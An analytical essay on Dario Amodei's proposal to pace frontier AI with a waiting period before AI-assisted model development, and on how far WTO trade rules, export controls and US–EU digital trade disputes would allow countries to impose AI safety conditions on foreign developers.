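The most detailed plan for a common constraint on the race is *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei 2026), published on 30 November 2026 by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. It outlines a law based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, outside evaluators inside companies, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and limits on the pace of the frontier. The speed limit would require a developer to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days after training a much more capable model before using it to make future models more capable. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment.

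The outline contains no rule for foreign developers that want to sell in the United States. Amodei relies mainly on diplomacy and export controls to handle foreign competition. The preceding essay, from September, proposed that democratic governments and industry jointly govern the pace of AI, and that the United States seek coordination with China while keeping its export controls. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, reports that Amodei answers worries about China by saying that America has other ways to restrain it and a large enough advantage to take reasonable precautions. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027*, adds that Amodei intends the principles for other countries' laws too.

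Amodei's plan would let the government block the commercial release of a model that poses an unacceptable risk. This power could become an access condition if it covered imported models, because a Chinese or French developer would then have to satisfy American officials before selling to Americans. The waiting period would be harder to enforce this way, because a foreign company could use a new model to design the next one the day after training it, and officials could not tell from the product.

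How much this matters depends on how far ahead the American developers are. If they wait and nobody else does, the wait can't postpone the world's first superintelligent AI by more than their lead, because after that a rival gets there first. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) estimate that a 60-day wait would delay the developer that waits by 126 days, and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The delay is this short because research continues with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. The table combines their figures with three possible leads, on the assumption that the rival continues at its own speed. The last row is for a stricter policy that would delay American developers by a year.

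| Delay to American developers | Lead of 90 days | Lead of 180 days | Lead of 365 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 37 days | 37 | 37 | 37 |
| 126 days | 90 | 126 | 126 |
| 365 days | 90 | 180 | 365 |

According to Parekh, Amodei thinks American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of China. With a lead of that size, the proposed wait would delay the whole world by about four months, and foreign developers would not undo it. Leakage becomes a serious problem only if the delay grows. Amodei's September essay hoped that slowing down would gain an extra year or two, and the American lead could cover one year at best. After that, the wait would mostly decide which country got there first. (A rival that learns by distilling American models would slow down too, which would make the lead last longer.)

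Amodei's critics disagree with him mainly about how much time is needed. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks making the risk very small will take many years of slower development, so China probably has to take part. He estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by only about two months. His estimates and those of Gould and Bostock are similar, but this is weak confirmation because both come from the AI Futures Project's model. The United States can act alone if a few months of extra safety work are enough, but needs a club that includes China if the work takes years.

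An American access condition could bring some developers into such a club. A Canadian or French developer that depends on American customers would have good reason to observe the wait and let evaluators confirm that it did. Chinese developers sell less to Americans and already face a growing list of bans on their products, so they would lose little more by refusing. For them to join, their government would also have to let foreign evaluators into its leading AI companies or persuade the US government to trust Chinese evaluators.

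Denying China chips could slow Chinese companies even when an access condition would not, because its effect doesn't depend on how much they sell in America. The September essay proposed that Washington stop selling China powerful AI chips and chipmaking equipment, and crack down on smuggling and on remote access to data centres abroad. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) describes the hostile response from China's commerce ministry. If the controls work, they lengthen the American lead and leave more time to wait.

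The export controls do not give China a reason to wait as well. In Barrett's and Nordhaus's models, a country can escape the penalty by joining. Amodei wants to keep the controls while seeking coordination, so under his plan China could adopt the same waiting period, admit evaluators and still not get the chips. Offering some chips in return would turn the controls into an incentive to join, but it would also shorten the lead that makes an American wait possible if China later broke the agreement.

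## Trade law and retaliation

A club that refuses outsiders' AI, or taxes their goods until they join, may violate its members' commitments under World Trade Organization (WTO) rules, which limit how badly the WTO's 166 members may treat one another's products. Some access conditions could qualify for the rules' health and security exceptions. But a powerful trading partner can retaliate without waiting for a ruling, as the United States has repeatedly threatened to do over the EU's digital rules.

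### Equal treatment and its exceptions

WTO members accept two duties of equal treatment. The most-favoured-nation rule requires a country that gives one trading partner an advantage to give it to every member. National treatment requires a country to treat imports no worse than local products. If Germany admits Canadian robots after one test, it can't demand three tests of similar robots from Korea, and it can't test Korean robots while exempting its own. A rule that names no country can still break these duties if it disadvantages imports in practice.

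The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) requires members to treat one another's goods alike and no worse than domestic goods (national treatment), and it forbids most import bans. The General Agreement on Trade in Services (GATS) is looser, requiring members to treat one another's services alike, with some exemptions, but to open their markets and give national treatment only in sectors they have listed. The Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade (TBT) covers standards for goods, which may restrict trade no more than a legitimate aim requires. Countries should base these standards on international ones where they exist.

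A government that breaks a duty under GATT or GATS can still defend itself by showing that its measure was necessary to protect life or health. It must also show that it did not discriminate arbitrarily or use safety as a "disguised restriction" on trade.

Both agreements also let a government take action "which it considers necessary" for its essential security interests. WTO panels have held that they can review such claims, although the United States maintains that each country is the only judge of its own security. In 2019 one panel decided that it could check whether a real emergency in international relations existed, and in 2022 others rejected the American security defence of tariffs on steel and aluminium. A peacetime rule against untested chatbots from friendly countries would probably not qualify for this exception.

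### A service, a file and a brake

The agreements date from before anyone sold access to an AI model, so lawyers have to fit AI into older categories.

| What the customer buys | Agreement most likely to apply |
|---|---|
| Answers from a hosted model | GATS |
| A downloaded file of weights | GATS or GATT (disputed) |
| A robot with a model inside | GATT and TBT |
| A brake that a model helped design | GATT, and perhaps TBT |

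Trager and colleagues concede that whether trade law applies to AI is debatable, but point to WTO rulings on other new technologies. In 2009, for instance, the WTO's appeal judges decided that China's promise to open the distribution of sound recordings also covered music sold over the internet. By the same reasoning, a promise from the 1990s to open computer services could cover a hosted chatbot. Sekine, in *EU’s AI Regulation and International Economic Law*, is more doubtful and considers the EU's AI Act difficult to evaluate under agreements not designed for such technology.

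A dispute over internet gambling suggests how WTO judges might treat a ban on a hosted model. Antigua complained that American laws stopped its companies from taking online bets from Americans. In 2005 the appeal judges treated the ban as a quota of zero, which broke an American promise to open the sector. They accepted that the ban was necessary to protect public morals. The United States still lost, because it couldn't show that the ban applied equally to American companies taking online bets on horse races. A government that shuts out foreign models for skipping safety tests would have to require the same tests of its own developers.

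WTO members have argued since the 1990s about whether a download is a good or a service. If Northlight, the imaginary developer in Toronto, mailed its weights to Frankfurt on a memory stick, GATT would cover at least the stick. If the bank downloaded the weights, GATS might apply instead, and the EU would have to treat Northlight and European firms equally only if it had listed the sector in its GATS commitments.

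A brake is clearly a good, but one designed with an uncertified AI model may be identical to one designed without it. Banning only the first therefore looks like discrimination between similar products, and the government would need to justify the ban under one of the exceptions.

### Would an AI condition pass the necessity test?

Trager and colleagues set out four things that WTO judges consider when a government claims that a measure was necessary:

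- how important the public interest is
- how much the measure contributes to it
- how far the measure restricts trade
- whether a less restrictive alternative is reasonably available.

South Korea required shops to sell imported beef separately from Korean beef to stop them from passing off the cheaper imported meat as local. The aim was legitimate, but Korea lost the resulting trade dispute because ordinary policing of fraud would have served that aim with less harm to imports.

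Trager and colleagues think AI restrictions would easily satisfy the requirement of importance because they protect people's lives, which seems right. When Canada challenged France's ban on asbestos, the appeal judges upheld the ban in 2001 and accepted that a country may choose how much risk to tolerate. They also allowed governments to rely on a respected minority of scientists. That would help a regulator worried about losing control of AI, because experts disagree about that risk, though France could point to people asbestos had already killed.

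Trager and colleagues acknowledge that how much a restriction contributes to its goal, and what alternatives to it exist, depend on its design. They conclude that the restrictions they propose would probably pass if these reduced risk effectively, partly because the restrictions would follow internationally agreed standards. No such standards exist yet, although the signatories of the Paris declaration have promised to work on them.

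Even with agreed standards, the broadest part of their proposal would be hard to defend. In the earlier example, a ban on Vietnamese software disrupted €10 million of trade to withhold €300,000 from a model's developer. Vietnam could argue that the importing country should restrict the model rather than the software. The importing country would then have to show that this would not protect it as much as it wanted. The table applies the same reasoning to other measures.

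| Measure | Weakest point | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Safety tests for every hosted model, local or foreign | People can download a similar model | Probably lawful, perhaps without needing an exception |
| Proof that foreign developers guard their weights | Officials can't inspect abroad, so they depend on certificates | Defensible if any competent inspector can issue one |
| Ban on all products made with uncertified AI | Most of the products are harmless | Probably unlawful |
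| Tariff on all goods from countries outside a club | Toys and food have nothing to do with AI safety | Almost certainly unlawful |

The first row is the most secure because a measure needs an exception only if it breaks a trade obligation. The AI Act's duties for model providers apply to Mistral, a French developer, as well as to OpenAI. Only foreign providers have to appoint a representative in the EU, but the EU could reply that a European company already has an address there. Sekine warns that the quality management system required of high-risk providers may be an onerous barrier to the European market. But an onerous rule isn't necessarily discriminatory, and a Canadian company would struggle to win a case merely by showing that compliance was expensive.

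### Shrimp, turtles and certified countries

Process rules raise a further problem because they concern what a developer does in another country. The leading case is about a 1989 American law to protect sea turtles, which drown in shrimp nets unless the nets have a device that lets them escape. The law banned shrimp from countries that the US government had not certified as protecting turtles adequately. India, Malaysia, Pakistan and Thailand complained to the WTO.

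In the 1998 US–Shrimp case, the WTO Appellate Body ruled that a country may sometimes make market access depend on how foreign producers work, even when the product itself is the same. It also found a sufficient connection between the United States and the sea turtles threatened by shrimp fishing, some of which swim through American waters. An AI regulator could make a similar argument about a pathogen or stolen model weights, which can also cross borders.

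But the United States lost because of how it had applied the law. It required other countries to adopt essentially the same programme it used at home, whatever their conditions. It had negotiated a turtle treaty with countries in the Americas but made no serious attempt to negotiate one with the four countries that complained, and it had given some countries three years to adapt and others four months. It also turned away shrimp from boats that used the device if their country had no certificate.

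Jurisdictional certification shares this last flaw, because Northlight would lose its European customers if Canada failed its audit. Certification is effective because it judges whole countries, which puts pressure on their governments, but that is also the feature a court is most likely to reject.

The United States kept its turtle law but changed how it applied it. It accepted programmes that were comparably effective, admitted shrimp from individual boats that used the device and offered to negotiate with the countries it had neglected. Malaysia challenged the revised version and lost in 2001. An AI club that wanted to stay within the law would accept other countries' methods if they worked, give every country the same time to adapt and offer China a genuine chance to negotiate. AI would still be a harder case than shrimp, because the United States relied on an exception for conserving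 natural resources, which requires a measure only to relate to its aim, while the health exception requires it to be necessary.

### Source code and trade agreements

Smaller trade agreements can also restrict what regulators demand from software companies. The agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada forbids each government from requiring a company to hand over its source code, or an algorithm expressed in it, as a condition of selling software. A Pacific trade agreement that includes Japan, Canada and Britain has a similar clause for mass-market software. Companies wanted these clauses because they feared that governments would pass their code to local competitors.

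The North American clause lets a regulator obtain code for a specific investigation or inspection. It's less clear whether that covers a routine check of every model before launch. It's also unclear whether a model's weights count as source code, since they are numbers that a computer produced in training. A regulator can avoid most of this uncertainty by testing the model through an API, but that won't reveal how the developer trained it. To learn that, the Commission can use the AI Act to request deeper access to a general-purpose model, including its source code. A treaty that barred such requests without an exception would weaken this power.

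Governments have become warier of these clauses. In 2023 the United States withdrew its support for one in talks among WTO members on electronic commerce, and the resulting agreement does not include one. Trade agreements could also help by setting out when each country will accept the other's safety tests. Sekine notes that the EU has been reluctant to include AI rules in its trade agreements, although other countries are starting to do so, and recommends that the EU include them.

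### Customs duties on downloads

In 1998, WTO members also promised not to charge customs duties on electronic transmissions. The promise covered software, according to the World Economic Forum's *MC14 in Yaoundé* (2026). Members kept renewing it until it lapsed on 30 March 2026, when a ministerial conference in Cameroon ended without agreement. The Office of the US Trade Representative's *Press Release Regarding the WTO’s 14th Ministerial Conference* (2026) blames Brazil and Turkey for blocking an extension to the end of 2030. Law360's *WTO General Council Meeting Concludes Without Decisions* reports that members took no decision on the promise in October either.

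Sixty-seven WTO members, about 40% of the total, have their own ban on such duties in the electronic commerce agreement described in Digital Watch's *WTO Ministerial*. The agreement runs on interim arrangements because other members have blocked it from becoming part of WTO law. Trade β Blog's *US, Brazil join India, Pakistan in querying WTO status of e-commerce deal* (2026) reports that India and Pakistan question the use of WTO staff and institutions for the agreement, and that the United States denies it is a WTO agreement. The EU and the United States also promised each other in August 2025 not to impose these duties.

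The lapse makes little practical difference to an AI border charge. IISD's *A Turning Point for Digital Trade Policy* (2026) argues that countries are unlikely to start charging duties immediately, because doing so is difficult in practice. A customs duty would also be a poor fit for AI, since it would apply only to imports. A tax on revenue from every untested model, local or foreign, would not be a customs duty and would be easier to defend.

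### Objections to the carbon border charge

The EU's carbon border charge is the closest thing to a legal test of a border measure against AI regulatory arbitrage. The EU designed it with trade law in mind, but it remains vulnerable to legal challenge because it depends on how a factory makes its steel and because its default values for unverified emissions differ by country.

Russia requested formal talks at the WTO in May 2025, arguing that the EU's carbon border charge and related parts of its carbon market discriminate against imports. Such talks are the first step in a dispute, and there appears to have been no ruling since. India objects that the charge makes poorer countries pay for a problem that richer ones largely caused. The trade agreement that India and the EU concluded in January 2026 left the charge in place, but India's government said it had obtained a promise that any flexibility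 the EU gave another country would extend to India. The United States complained about the burden on its smaller companies, and the EU promised in August 2025 to work on further flexibilities.

India and the United States have both gained more by bargaining than Russia has by litigating. An AI charge would probably prompt similar requests, and granting exemptions in response would carry a legal risk. If the EU excused American developers from a safety test but not Canadian ones, Canada could accuse it of breaking the most-favoured-nation rule.

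### A court without an appeal stage

A country that wins a WTO case may not be able to enforce the ruling. A ruling takes effect only once any appeal is over, and the Appellate Body, which needs three judges for each case, has been unable to hear new appeals since December 2019 because the United States blocked appointments. The loser can therefore suspend a ruling indefinitely by appealing. The United States did this in 2020, after a WTO panel found that its tariffs on Chinese goods broke the rules.

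The EU, China, Japan, Canada, Britain and others have agreed to send appeals in disputes among themselves to arbitrators instead. Canada could therefore get a final ruling on a European AI condition. The United States, India and Russia have not joined, so the losing side in a case between the EU and any of them could still block the ruling.

Even with a functioning court, a full dispute would take years, and Northlight would have replaced the excluded model several times before it ended. The winner gets no compensation for sales lost in the meantime. If the loser won't change its law, the winner may raise tariffs by roughly the amount of the continuing harm.

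Without an appeal stage, governments have more freedom to impose legally doubtful AI conditions but less protection from retaliation. If a European condition cost American developers €1 billion a year, WTO rules would limit American retaliation to about the same amount, but retaliation outside those rules would have no limit. Each extra percentage point of tariff on the roughly €500 billion of goods the EU sells to the United States each year would amount to about €5 billion.

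WTO members have discussed reform since 2022 with little progress. Trade β Blog's *General Council chair acknowledges WTO reform schedule is ‘overloaded’* (2026) reports that the United States repeated in October that it wants to change the most-favoured-nation rule. The United States has its own reasons for wanting this, but a weaker rule would also make it easier for an AI club to discriminate against countries outside it.

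### American threats over European digital rules

The United States has made most of its recent threats under Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974. This provision lets the government impose tariffs and other penalties if its own trade officials find that a foreign practice unfairly burdens American commerce. According to DW, it became more important after the Supreme Court struck down President Trump's largest tariffs.

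American pressure on foreign digital rules began early in Trump's second term. Skadden's *Trump Revives and Expands the Battle Over Digital Services Taxes* (2025) describes a White House memorandum of February 2025 on foreign digital taxes. In an accompanying fact sheet, the White House also promised to scrutinise two EU laws: the Digital Markets Act (DMA), on competition, and the Digital Services Act (DSA), on online content. In August the United States and the EU issued a joint statement limiting most American tariffs on EU goods to 15%. Days later, Trump threatened further tariffs on countries with digital taxes or regulations, as Deccan Herald's *EU rejects Trump's claim of unfair digital rules targeting US tech* reports. He also threatened to restrict exports of American technology and chips, according to The Journal. The Commission replied that regulating economic activity in the EU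 was its "sovereign right".

In December 2025 the EU fined Elon Musk's social network X €120 million under the DSA. The US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer, said the EU had agreed to language against discrimination toward American digital companies, according to Bloomberg Government's *Greer ‘Disappointed’ in EU Treatment of US Tech After Trade Deal* (2025). The same month, Greer's office threatened fees or restrictions on European service companies. Greer's office named several, including SAP and Mistral, according to Accounting Today's *US threatens to retaliate against EU firms over digital tax*. A restriction on Mistral would limit one AI developer's market access because of how Europe treats other companies, and would serve no safety purpose.

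In June 2026 Trump threatened a 100% tariff on EU countries planning new digital taxes (Law360, *Trump Threatens 100% Tariff For EU Nations Planning DSTs*). On 23 July the EU fined Google €890 million under the DMA, and the next day Trump announced a Section 301 investigation and predicted "a substantial TARIFF" (Superville and Binkley, 2026, *Trump says the US will investigate EU trade practices*). Greer said the fine endangered both the 2025 trade deal and talks on digital regulation (Euronews, 2026, *EU seeks dialogue with US as tensions rise after Google fine*). The Commission said it would try to calm the dispute.

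It is unclear whether USTR formally opened that investigation. On 25 November, it proposed a 15% tariff on EU goods over excess manufacturing capacity rather than digital rules. Comments are due by 5 January 2027, and hearings follow on 25 January (Financial News, *USTR proposes 15% tariff on EU goods*, 2026). The EU might still accept changes to its digital laws in return for a lower tariff on cars, since negotiators can trade concessions across subjects.

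### Did the pressure change the AI Act?

The EU has made some concessions. In the August 2025 statement, it confirmed it would not introduce network usage fees, which would have made large online services pay telecoms companies for carrying their traffic. Greer also claimed in April 2026 that American pressure had helped stop France from raising its digital tax to 6%, according to The Korea Times (2026). But the EU kept the DMA and the DSA, and fined American companies under both after Trump threatened tariffs.

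The argument that the United States influenced the AI Act rests mostly on timing. The Commission proposed delaying the Act's duties for high-risk systems in November 2025, three months after Trump's threat against digital regulations. But in July the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and Mistral, had already asked for a two-year pause, and the technical standards were unfinished.

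More tellingly, the EU's duties for general-purpose models, which matter most to the big American developers, began on schedule, as did the Commission's power to fine those developers. If the delay had been mainly a concession to Washington, these would have been the obvious rules to postpone. American pressure may have made the delay easier to agree, but the public evidence doesn't show that it was decisive.

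The threats could still influence how the Commission uses its powers. An official considering whether to withdraw an American AI model must now think about car exports as well as safety. If the Commission decided not to bring a case, nobody outside it would know.

### Safety measure or disguised protection?

American complaints about European digital rules have some basis. *The Case for Using Section 301 to Retaliate Against Discriminatory EU Policies* (2026), from ITIF, a Washington think tank partly funded by technology companies, argues that the DMA discriminates against American firms. The DMA applies only to companies above certain size thresholds, and most of those companies are American. A computing threshold for AI could have a similar effect, because American developers train many of the largest models. These thresholds could also have a non-discriminatory purpose, since the largest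 platforms have the most power over their rivals and the largest models may be the most dangerous. Most of the regulated companies would be American in either case, so their nationality alone can't show whether the rules are discriminatory.

In *The Age of AI Nationalism and Its Effects* (2024), the political economist Susan Ariel Aaronson separates policies that build up AI at home from those that hamper foreign AI, and calls the second kind AI nationalism. She warns that such policies could backfire and divide the world into AI haves and have-nots. Her definition applies whether or not a government intends to hamper foreign AI, which is useful because a government can sincerely want safety and still write a rule that mainly burdens foreigners.

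A rule's design is better evidence of whether it is protectionist than its stated purpose. A government that cares about safety has reason to test its own developers just as strictly, publish the standard and admit any foreign model that passes. If a European rule let Mistral skip a test that a similar Canadian model had to pass, that would strongly suggest protectionism. The American order removing DeepSeek from federal agencies also looks more like exclusion than a safety condition, because no test result can lift it. Concern about data going to China may still justify it on security grounds.

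A rule can improve safety and also protect domestic firms. European developers may support strict tests because they expect foreign rivals to find them harder to pass, and the tests may still catch a dangerous model. Trade law can allow such a rule even if domestic firms benefit. The government must show that the rule improves safety enough to justify the harm to trade, and that it could not reasonably have achieved the same safety with less harm.
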